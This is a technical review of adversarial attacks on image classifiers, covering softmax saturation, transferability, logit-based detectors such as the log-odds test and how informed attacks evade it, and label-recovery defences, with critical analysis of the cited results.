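Ozbulak and colleagues explain the effect with two lemmas about softmax under limited numerical precision. The first is that once the top class's probability has rounded to 1, raising its logit further doesn't change the output. The second is that raising the top class's logit doesn't raise its probability if the logit of another class with a nonzero probability rises by more.

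The second lemma holds when those two classes have nearly all the probability, but not in general. For example, with logits of 5, 3 and 1 for cat, dog and ship, raising the cat logit by 2 and the dog logit by 2.05 increases the probability of cat from 0.867 to 0.874, because ship loses most of its probability.

The second lemma does apply to their other attack, in which the attacker raises the logits of two wrong classes together and pushes harder on whichever is behind. Once both are far ahead of the other 998 classes, the confidence depends only on the gap between the two. It is 0.60 whether the logits are 100 and 99.6 or 500 and 499.6. An attacker who raised five classes equally could keep the confidence near 0.2. Someone who judged these attacks by confidence would consider them weak.

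### Confidence and transfer

Ozbulak and colleagues measured strength independently by checking whether the attacked images also fooled another model. They took 2,500 ImageNet images that AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50 all labelled correctly, attacked each model for over 500 steps, and tested the results on the other two after every step. When they attacked VGG-16 with a single target class, its confidence jumped to 1 almost immediately, while the share of images that fooled ResNet-50 kept growing. With two target classes, the confidence stayed near 0.6 as that share grew.

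The experiment excluded 200 to 500 images per pair of models because these had not transferred after 500 steps. This exclusion guarantees that the transfer rate reaches 100%, so the experiment doesn't show how often such attacks transfer. It does show that transfer can improve while confidence stays the same.

The main limitation is that Ozbulak and colleagues didn't cap the size of the perturbation, apart from requiring valid pixel values. More steps can change the image more, which could explain both the higher logits and the better transfer. They say that adding a distance penalty would make the changes subtler without affecting their results for the logits and confidence, but they didn't use one in these experiments.

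Weng and colleagues provide a fairer test, because they limited every pixel change to 16 out of 255. They attacked ResNet-50 and measured how often DenseNet-121, another ImageNet classifier, also gave the target label:

| Objective | 20 steps | 100 steps | 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted cross-entropy | 27.0% | 40.2% | 42.7% |
| Targeted cross-entropy with a temperature of 5 | 33.3% | 69.9% | 77.8% |
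| Target logit | 31.4% | 64.0% | 71.8% |

Confidence on ResNet-50 couldn't have distinguished most of these results. If the target's logit is at least 10 higher than those of the other 999 classes, its probability is at least 0.957, and a larger lead can add very little. Yet with the target-logit objective, transfer more than doubled between steps 20 and 300. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023) describes earlier work that similarly concluded that researchers had underestimated targeted attacks because they stopped them after a few iterations.

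Transfer also depends on the target class. With cross-entropy, 77.4% of images transferred when Weng and colleagues targeted the runner-up class, but only 7.0% did when they targeted the lowest-ranked class. Confidence on ResNet-50 was probably close to 1 in both cases, because an attacker with full access to a standard model can usually reach any target.

A very large logit doesn't guarantee good transfer either. Weng and colleagues' cosine objective doesn't reward longer features, yet 77.2% of images transferred with it after 300 steps, more than with the target-logit objective. Ozbulak and colleagues also warn against relying on the highest logit alone, because it is lower when an attack has several targets.

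### Detecting over-optimised images

Unusually large logits can still give an attack away. In *Not All Adversarial Examples Require a Complex Defense*, the same three researchers use them to build a simple detector. For each class, they collect the logits of correctly labelled training images and find the first and third quartiles, Q₁ and Q₃. The detector flags any image whose predicted class has a logit above:

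T = Q₃ + k (Q₃ − Q₁)

For instance, if the quartiles are 14 and 18 and k is 3.9, the threshold is 33.6. Each class needs its own threshold because the logits of natural images vary between classes. The researchers then looked for the smallest k that flagged no genuine image in the training or test set, and measured how far an attack could exceed the resulting thresholds. They used the basic iterative method and the Carlini-Wagner attack, with 500 images per class for each data set.

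| Data set and model | Genuine images flagged at k = 3 | Smallest k that flags none | Share of the logit range above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet-5 | 0% | 2.2 | 26% |
| CIFAR-10, extended LeNet-5 | 0.07% | 4.9 | 68% |
| ImageNet, VGG-16 | 0.03% | 4.6 | 75% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 0.009% | 3.9 | 79% |
| ImageNet, Inception-v3 | 0.07% | 4.9 | 89% |

The researchers describe the last column as the approximate proportion of adversarial examples detected, but they calculate it for each class from only the threshold and the highest logit that any adversarial example reached. They subtract the threshold from that logit and divide the difference by the logit. With a threshold of 50 and a highest logit of 250, the result is 80%, even if only one of the 500 images exceeded the threshold and the detector would therefore catch only 0.2% of them.

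They attribute the rise in the last column to image resolution. This is plausible because an attacker who can change more pixels can combine more small effects on a logit. But the networks and the number of classes also differ between the data sets. The three ImageNet models range from 75% to 89%, although two of them use the same resolution.

The detector misses any attack that keeps its logits in the natural range. The researchers acknowledge that an attacker who knows the thresholds can add a limit on the logits to the attack's objective, and they recommend the method only as a first filter that takes little computation. It would also miss many attacks that aren't designed to evade detection, such as the MNIST attacks that lowered the average highest logit.

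### Do trajectories measure robustness?

If the final confidence reveals so little, the whole trajectory might say more about how well a model resists attacks. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, tested this on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes. Durgule trained the same small network, with two convolutional layers, in three ways: on clean images, and with adversarial training at budgets of 0.1 and 0.2 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. PGD-20 with three random restarts then gave these accuracies:

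| Training | Clean images | Attack budget 0.1 | Attack budget 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | 91.61% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial, budget 0.1 | 86.02% | 72.98% | 8.35% |
| Adversarial, budget 0.2 | 84.43% | 75.26% | 68.24% |

For the trajectories, Durgule attacked 3,000 correctly labelled images per model from a single random start, and after each step recorded the cross-entropy loss, the similarity between successive gradients, and whether the label had changed. The average loss rose quickly on the standard model and much more slowly on the two adversarially trained models. After 20 steps, those two had similar average losses, 0.388 and 0.440, but their accuracy at a budget of 0.2 differed by almost 60 percentage points. Durgule concludes from this that average loss doesn't reliably show how robust a model is.

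By contrast, Durgule reports that the models differed clearly in how many steps the attack took to produce the first wrong label. The standard model usually failed after the first step. The failures of the model trained at 0.1 were spread over many steps, and the model trained at 0.2 labeled many images correctly throughout the attack.

However, the loss curves and failure steps come from attacks with a budget of 0.1, not 0.2. At 0.1, the two adversarially trained models are almost equally robust, with accuracies of 72.98% and 75.26%, so their similar loss curves aren't surprising. A fair test would compare the curves at 0.2. Durgule recorded those trajectories but doesn't present them.

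The same problem weakens the result for failure steps. At a budget of 0.1, about 85% of the images that the first model labelled correctly before the attack survive it, compared with 89% for the second. An attack with a single start is no stronger than one with three restarts, so if the 3,000 images were typical, at least these shares should have survived in the recorded trajectories. Most of the images would then fall into the same group for both models. Durgule shows the failure steps only in a graph without counts, so it is hard to tell how clear the separation was.

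The two models differed much more in gradient similarity than in loss. The average cosine at the first step was 0.758 for the model trained at 0.1 and 0.198 for the one trained at 0.2, though the paper's abstract describes the gradient patterns of the adversarially trained models as similar. The model with less stable gradients was more robust at a budget of 0.2, so stable gradients aren't a sign of robustness here.

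The study has one author and tests one small architecture on one data set, and Durgule cautions against treating the results as universal. The results support the modest conclusion that a smooth loss curve doesn't prove a model is robust, but they don't establish that failure steps are a better measure than loss.

### Problems with counting steps

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021) show in *Probabilistic Margins for Instance Reweighting in Adversarial Training* that failure steps, the number of steps an attack needs to change the label, can overstate an image's robustness. In their example, PGD failed to change an image's label in 50 steps because the loss stopped rising after about 14. A version of PGD with momentum and a better choice of step size changed the label at step 15.

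The count is also coarse. If an attack stops after ten steps, an image that was about to be misclassified gets the same count as one that no attack could change. Wang and colleagues found such vulnerable images among the CIFAR-10 images with the maximum count. This affected GAIRAT, a training method that gives less weight to images that survive more steps. GAIRAT improved accuracy under PGD with 100 steps, but did much worse than ordinary adversarial training under a Carlini-Wagner attack.

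Wang and colleagues prefer the difference between the correct class's probability and the highest wrong probability. Unlike a step count, this difference varies continuously and depends only on the model and the image, not on the attack's path. But it saturates, as probabilities do. In Wei and colleagues' example, it would have stayed at 1 for eight steps. *Learning Sample Reweighting for Accuracy and Adversarial Robustness* (2022) adds that even near the boundary, a difference in probabilities may not match the true distance to it.

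### Better records of an attack

Final confidence does answer one practical question, which is whether a system that rejects uncertain predictions would accept the wrong label. It is a poor basis for comparing attacks with different stopping rules. It is also a poor basis for comparing standard models with adversarially trained ones, whose logits are usually smaller. Other records reveal more, as the ten-step attack on the digit 1 illustrates:

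| Record | Result in the ten-step attack | What it reveals | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final confidence | 0.993 | How certain the model is of its final label | Saturates, and depends on the stopping rule |
| Logit lead over a rival at each step | Lead over 4 falls from 1,485 to 141 in eight steps, then to −117 | Progress before and after the label changes | Depends on the scale of the logits |
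| First failing step | 9 for any wrong label, 10 for the target | When the attack succeeds | Depends on the step size and the path |
| Perturbation size | At most 10 of 784 pixels | How much the attacker had to change | Depends on the distance measure |

For an untargeted attack, the most useful lead to record is the margin, the true class's logit minus the largest other logit, because it becomes negative exactly when the attack succeeds. Carlini and Wagner proposed testing defences with high-confidence examples, but setting their parameter κ to 20 or to 40 gives a confidence of practically 1 in both cases, so only the lead in logits distinguishes examples made with the two settings.

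The difference between a strong attack and a confident one is clearest when strength is measured by perturbation size. *An Efficient and Margin-Approaching Zero-Confidence Adversarial Attack* (2019) presents an attack that looks for the smallest change that causes an error. The paper describes the attack as strong because it finds smaller changes than earlier attacks of the same kind, even though the wrong class barely outscores the correct one in the resulting images. According to *AttackBench* (2024), researchers who evaluate minimum-norm attacks often report the median size of the change, the budget at which half of the attacks succeed.

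The same record can describe the model. *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) reports the average distance from 1,000 Fashion-MNIST images to the nearest boundary an attack could find. Adversarial training with PGD increased this distance under both the L2 and the max norm, even though the training attacks limited only the max norm. These distances may be overestimates, since the attack can miss a closer boundary.

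*Wild Patterns* (2017) argues against using the smallest change as the main test of security, because a real attacker has little reason to stop at the decision boundary and will probably use the whole perturbation budget to make the error as certain as possible. This supports high-confidence attacks, but "confidence" in the paper's formula is the margin loss, which doesn't saturate as a probability does.

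*Wild Patterns* recommends testing a model at increasing budgets and plotting its accuracy against the budget. In one example, a robot's vision system recognised 28 household objects, and a defence rejected images whose features were far from all the training examples. The defence helped only at small budgets, because larger changes gave the attacked images features like those of the target class, although the images still didn't look like the target object. Durgule's results also show why a single budget isn't enough. The two adversarially trained models differ by about 2 percentage points at a budget of 0.1 and by about 60 at 0.2.

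## Can the correct label be recovered from the change in scores?

If an attack lowers the correct class's score more than any other, undoing part of the attack should raise that score most. A defender could then find the original label even while the model's prediction is still wrong. Several defences rely on this idea, so their success rates are a practical test of whether attacks change scores this way.

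Two of the attacks on the toy cat picture, whose clean logits were 5, 3 and 1, show when the idea works. Suppose the defender manages to undo a fifth of each attack:

| | Cat (correct) | Dog | Ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack that lowers cat | 2 | 3 | −0.5 |
| After undoing a fifth | 2.6 | 3 | −0.2 |
| Change | +0.6 | 0 | +0.3 |
| Attack that raises dog | 5 | 6 | −0.5 |
| After undoing a fifth | 5 | 5.4 | −0.2 |
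| Change | 0 | −0.6 | +0.3 |

The model still predicts dog in both cases. After the first attack, cat rises most, so the defender correctly picks cat. After the second, ship rises most, so the defender wrongly picks ship. The rule therefore works only if the correct class fell the most during the attack. Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the result. With only two classes, the rule can't fail, because the correct class's score must have fallen relative to the other's.

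In practice the defender doesn't have the clean image and has to guess the way back to it.

### The log-odds test

Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, use random noise. They suppose that an attack is so closely fitted to one image that noise partly cancels it, whereas the scores of a clean image should stay fairly stable. Their test compares log-odds, which are differences between two logits. If the model predicts class y, the test has five steps:

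1. The defender adds noise η to the image x many times and records the logits. Roth and colleagues used 256 noisy copies for each type and strength of noise.
2. For every other class c, the defender calculates how much c gains on the predicted class, averaged over the noisy copies: G = average of [z_c(x + η) − z_y(x + η)] − [z_c(x) − z_y(x)].
3. Some pairs of classes shift more than others even on clean images. The defender therefore subtracts the mean gain for that pair on clean training images and divides by its standard deviation.
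4. If the result reaches a threshold for any class, the test flags the image as attacked. Each pair has its own threshold, and together they should flag fewer than 1% of clean images.
5. The class that exceeds its threshold by the most is the estimate of the original label.

Suppose that adding noise in the first toy attack has the same effect as undoing a fifth of the attack. Cat then gains 0.6 on dog, and ship gains 0.3. If both classes normally gain 0.1 on clean dog pictures, with standard deviations of 0.1 for cat and 0.2 for ship, the standardised gains are 5 for cat and 1 for ship. With a threshold of 3, the test flags the picture and picks cat as the correct label. If the standard deviations were instead 0.2 for cat and 0.05 for ship, the standardised gains would be 2.5 and 4, and the test would pick ship. The class that "gains most" is therefore the one whose gain is largest relative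 to what is normal for that pair of classes.

The table gives results for PGD with 20 steps and budgets of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 2/255 on ImageNet:

| Data set and model | Accuracy under attack, no defence | Clean images flagged | Attacked images flagged | Accuracy under attack, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, wide residual network | 2.6% | 0.2% | 99.1% | 92.7% |
| CIFAR-10, seven-layer network | 3.9% | 0.8% | 95.0% | 89.5% |
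| CIFAR-10, four-layer network | 14.5% | 1.4% | 93.8% | 67.6% |
| ImageNet, Inception v3 | 7.2% | 1.9% | 99.6% | – |
| ImageNet, VGG-16 | 6.1% | 0.3% | 99.9% | – |

The corrected accuracies are within 6 percentage points of the models' accuracy on clean images. Roth and colleagues obtained them by adding a small classifier to the fifth step. It takes all the standardised gains as input, and they trained it on images attacked with PGD. The last column therefore shows that the gains contain enough information to identify the correct class, but not how often that class gains the most. On Carlini-Wagner images, which were not in the classifier's training data, the seven-layer network's corrected accuracy was 77.9%.

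The test relies on the model's predictions around an attacked image and doesn't assume that the image lies close to a decision boundary. Roth and colleagues found that attacked images were slightly further from the nearest boundary than clean ones, with average L2 distances of 0.37 and 0.27. When they averaged the model's predictions over many random directions, the attacked image lay in a narrow cone with the correct class on either side. Noise therefore tends to move the image back towards the correct class. In their experiments, noise raised the correct class's probability faster than any other class's, but never enough to make it the highest, so the test uses gains rather than the model's label for the noisy copies.

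### Attackers who know the test

Roth and colleagues also tried an attack that took the noise into account. The detection rate on the three CIFAR-10 models fell to between 71% and 81%, and the corrected accuracy to about 56%. They considered these rates high compared with an undefended network.

A stronger informed attack left almost nothing of the defence. Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019), in *Are Odds Really Odd?*, first confirmed on another CIFAR-10 network that the test detects ordinary attacks. They then made adversarial images whose scores, with and without noise, resemble those of genuine images. These images still fooled the classifier more than 99% of the time. The table shows detection rates when each detector flags 1% of clean images:

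| Detector | Attack that ignores this detector | Attack that takes it into account |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds test | 96.6% | 0.3% |
| Neural network trained on clean and noisy logits | 99.9% | 0.0% |
| The same, retrained on the informed attacker's images | 26.6% | 0.4% |
| The same, retrained over 25 rounds of new attacks | 49.4% | 0.6% |

Flagging 1% of all images at random would give a higher detection rate than any in the last column. By these measures, the attacked images looked more normal than genuine ones. Hosseini and colleagues conclude that logits can't be used to detect adversarial examples. Tests of four detectors on one network can't establish a claim that broad, but retraining a detector on the new attacks clearly didn't help.

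Another independent evaluation, *Beware the Black-Box* (Mahmood, Gurevin and colleagues, 2020), tested nine defences, including the log-odds test, on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST against attackers who can't see the model's internals. Seven of the nine improved security by less than 25% compared with an undefended network. That count alone doesn't show whether the log-odds test was one of the seven.

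### Comparing scores before and after purification

Xuan and colleagues developed their account of logit changes to build a defence called adversarial logit update. Instead of noise, they use a purifier, a model that tries to remove the attack from the image. The defender records the logits z′ of the image as received and the logits ẑ of the purified version. An ordinary purification defence predicts the class with the largest ẑᵢ, whereas adversarial logit update predicts the class with the largest rise, ẑᵢ − z′ᵢ. If a purifier undid a fifth of the first toy attack, the ordinary defence would still predict dog, but adversarial logit update would predict cat.

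On a clean image there is no attack to undo, so the largest rise has little to do with the correct label. The defender therefore adds up the absolute changes of all the logits and applies the update only if the sum exceeds the total for 99.5% of clean training images. Otherwise, the defender uses the ordinary prediction.

In a small test on a standard CIFAR-10 model, Xuan and colleagues used a purifier trained on PGD-20 images. They report these accuracies:

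| Attack | No defence | Purification | Purification and update |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-20 | 0% | 18% | 70% |
| Carlini-Wagner, max norm | 3% | 65% | 88% |
| Carlini-Wagner, L2 | 41% | 57% | 80% |
| AutoAttack | 0% | 55% | 78% |

Under PGD-20, at least 52% of the images still had a wrong label after purification even though the correct class had gained the most. This result is more direct evidence for the pattern than the corrected accuracies of the log-odds test, because it involves no extra classifier trained to find the label.

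The 30% of failures are limited evidence about the pattern, because an imperfect purifier can also cause them. A perfect purifier would return the clean image, and the update would then select the class whose score had fallen most during the attack. If the earlier figure of 99.69% means that the correct class fell the most, and if it applies to this model, the update would then recover the correct label after nearly every successful attack. Most of the failures would therefore come from the purifier. The update only needs purification to move the attacked image part of the way back, even if that image is far from a boundary. A large fall in the correct class's score helps, because even partial purification then produces a clear rise.

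### Why accuracy under attack exceeded clean accuracy

The full system from Xuan and colleagues uses a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and reconstructs the image from it. They train it only on clean images. Given a new image, the system searches for the code whose reconstruction is closest to that image. The reconstruction should keep the visible content but not the changes made by the attack. In their best version, they also train the classifier on reconstructed images.

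| Data set | Clean images | PGD-20 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89.25% | 97.97% | 89.72% |
| CIFAR-100 | 65.02% | 81.35% | 59.54% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 50.43% | 63.52% | 49.24% |

A system's robust accuracy is the share of images it labels correctly whatever the attacker does within the budget. The attacker can always leave an image unchanged, so robust accuracy can't exceed the accuracy on clean images, which is 89.25% on CIFAR-10. The 97.97% measured under PGD-20 therefore can't be the system's robust accuracy. The system mislabelled at least 8.72% of the images when clean but labelled them correctly after PGD-20. If an attacker had chosen the worse of the clean and PGD-20 versions of each image, the system would have labelled between 87.22% and 89.25% correctly, and a better attack could lower this further.

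Xuan and colleagues attribute the gap to difficult images, on which the model ranks the correct class just behind a similar one. For example, a cat picture might have logits of 4 for cat, 4.5 for dog and 1 for ship. Without an attack, the system gives the ordinary prediction, dog. An attack might change the logits to 1, 7 and 1, and a purifier that undid half of this change would bring them to 2.5, 5.75 and 1. The purifier raises the cat logit by 1.5, more than any other, so the update indicates cat.

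This can only happen if the attacker keeps lowering the true label's score on an image the model already mislabels. The drop then reveals the correct class to the defender. An attacker trying to make the system's final answer wrong would leave such an image alone. Xuan and colleagues gave the attacker gradients through both the autoencoder and the classifier, but the result suggests that the attack didn't properly target the comparison that produces the final answer.

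They acknowledge that the system is vulnerable to a stronger attack designed for defences that use randomness or block gradients. This attack disrupts the autoencoder so that it can't recover the clean image. They suggest a design change that should prevent this, but give no accuracy figures for the attack or the changed design.

### Learning to correct the logits

Li and colleagues train a small two-layer network that takes the 1,000 ImageNet logits of a single image and returns corrected ones, without comparing two sets of scores. The training data mix clean and attacked images, so the network should restore the correct label of an attacked image and keep the label of a clean one unchanged. With ResNet-50, accuracy under PGD rose from 0% to 72.39%, while accuracy on clean images fell from 76.13% to 73.85%.

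With another network, DenseNet-121, the corrected accuracy was 88.29% on attacked images but only 72.20% on clean ones. The same limit on robust accuracy applies. Li and colleagues compare the result to label leaking, in which attacked images contain clues to their true labels. Their method uses only one set of logits, so the clues can be used without comparing scores from before and after the attack.

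The clues differ between attacks. Li and colleagues tested each correction network on 1,000 images that ResNet-50 had labelled correctly, using the attack from its training and others:

| Attack on the test images | Trained on PGD | Trained on DeepFool | Trained on Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 75.4% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| DeepFool | 54.5% | 76.1% | 73.5% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 10.3% | 19.2% | 66.8% |

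To see what the networks had learned, Li and colleagues measured how strongly each input logit affected the correction. For PGD, the most influential logits often belonged to the same few classes regardless of the image, especially "manhole cover". When they lowered the logits of ten such classes by 20, the correction almost always failed. For DeepFool, the most influential logit belonged to the correct class. They attribute this to the fact that DeepFool stops just past the boundary, which leaves the correct class with a high score that the network can learn to favour.

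The method assumes that future attacks will leave the same traces as those in the training data. It makes no assumption about the distance to the boundary, although DeepFool's traces depend on the image being close to it. The classifier was the same throughout, so the poor results for other attacks support the view that the objective and stopping rule affect the final scores. But the attacks also differed in their budgets and distance measures, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the objective or the stopping rule.

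### Attacking the image a second time

A defender can also recover the original label by attacking the adversarial image again. In *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities*, Morimoto, Morita and Ono (2026) lower the score of the image's current label until the label changes, then take the new label as the original one. To justify this, they assume that the image lies very close to the boundary with its original class, that all other classes have low logits, and that the model is nearly linear around the image.

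Their experiments met the first assumption almost perfectly. On CIFAR-10, the basic iterative method had moved the images by an average L2 distance of 0.270, and the second attack needed only 0.0008 to change the label again. For untargeted attacks, the method recovered more than 90% of the original labels for all seven attacks and three data sets, with 1,000 images each. Targeted attacks were harder to reverse, especially when the attacker chose a class that the model had ranked low on the clean image. These are the recovery rates on CIFAR-10 when the second attack was the basic iterative method:

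| First attack | Untargeted | Target ranked second | Target ranked third | Target ranked fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method | 99.2% | 95.7% | 27.1% | 12.2% |
| Basic iterative method | 100% | 99.8% | 93.7% | 84.8% |
| Jacobian-based saliency map attack | 99.3% | 99.3% | 89.5% | 76.6% |

A single large step towards a low-ranked target can move the image so far that a third class lies between the attacked image and the original. The second attack then stops at the third class.

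Morimoto and colleagues also added random noise to 25 copies of each image and took a majority vote. Noise should restore the original label only about half the time when an image is next to a flat boundary. At the best noise level, the vote restored the original label for 98.8% of ImageNet images attacked with the basic iterative method. Morimoto and colleagues infer that the adversarial region bulges into the region of the correct class, which fits the cones that Roth and colleagues describe. Noise alone probably worked better here because the images were so close to the boundary.

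The second attack finds a neighbouring class, which need not be the class whose score fell most. Suppose a cat picture starts with logits of 10 for cat, 4 for dog and 2 for ship, and the classes respond equally and separately to the pixels:

| Logits of cat, dog and ship after the first attack | Class with the largest rise if a fifth is undone | Class a second attack reaches first |
|---|---|---|
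| 6.94, 7.06, 2 | Cat | Cat |
| 1, 10, 2 | Cat | Ship |

In the second row, the cat score has fallen so far that ship is now the runner-up. A very large fall therefore makes recovery easier for Xuan and colleagues' method but harder for this one. High recovery rates with a second attack show that the first attack stopped early, but they are weak evidence of whether it suppressed the correct class.

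The method also needs a separate detector, because applying the second attack to a correctly labelled clean image produces a wrong label. With one detector on CIFAR-10, the combined system labelled 90.4% of attacked images correctly, but the detector flagged about 14% of clean images as attacked. Morimoto and colleagues didn't test attackers who knew about the defence. Such an attacker would probably keep images away from the boundary, and an ordinary PGD attack that uses its whole budget may already do so.

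### What the successes and failures imply

The results against fixed attacks support the claim that PGD and similar attacks usually suppress the correct class relative to the others. Otherwise, the update could hardly have raised accuracy under PGD-20 from 18% to 70%. But the results don't reliably show how often this suppression happens, because every recovery rate also depends on the purifier, the added classifier or the distance to the boundary.

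The correct class may have lost score even when the log-odds test fails against informed attackers. The test works only if the correct class lost score during the attack and noise restores part of the loss. Hosseini and colleagues prevented noise from restoring the score, but the correct class probably still lost some. If an attacked cat picture has scores like those of a genuine dog picture, its cat score should be low, since cat usually scores much lower on dog pictures than on cat pictures. A defender who never sees the clean image may therefore be unable to detect the drop.

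Their ordinary and informed attacks both used 50 steps of PGD with the same budget and differed only in the objective. With the ordinary objective, noise moved the scores back towards the correct class, but with the informed one this bias disappeared. Greedy steps alone therefore can't explain why adversarial scores usually recover under noise. The cone of the correct class around the attacked image also disappeared, although the model was the same, so the cone depends on where the objective leads the attack as well as on the model.
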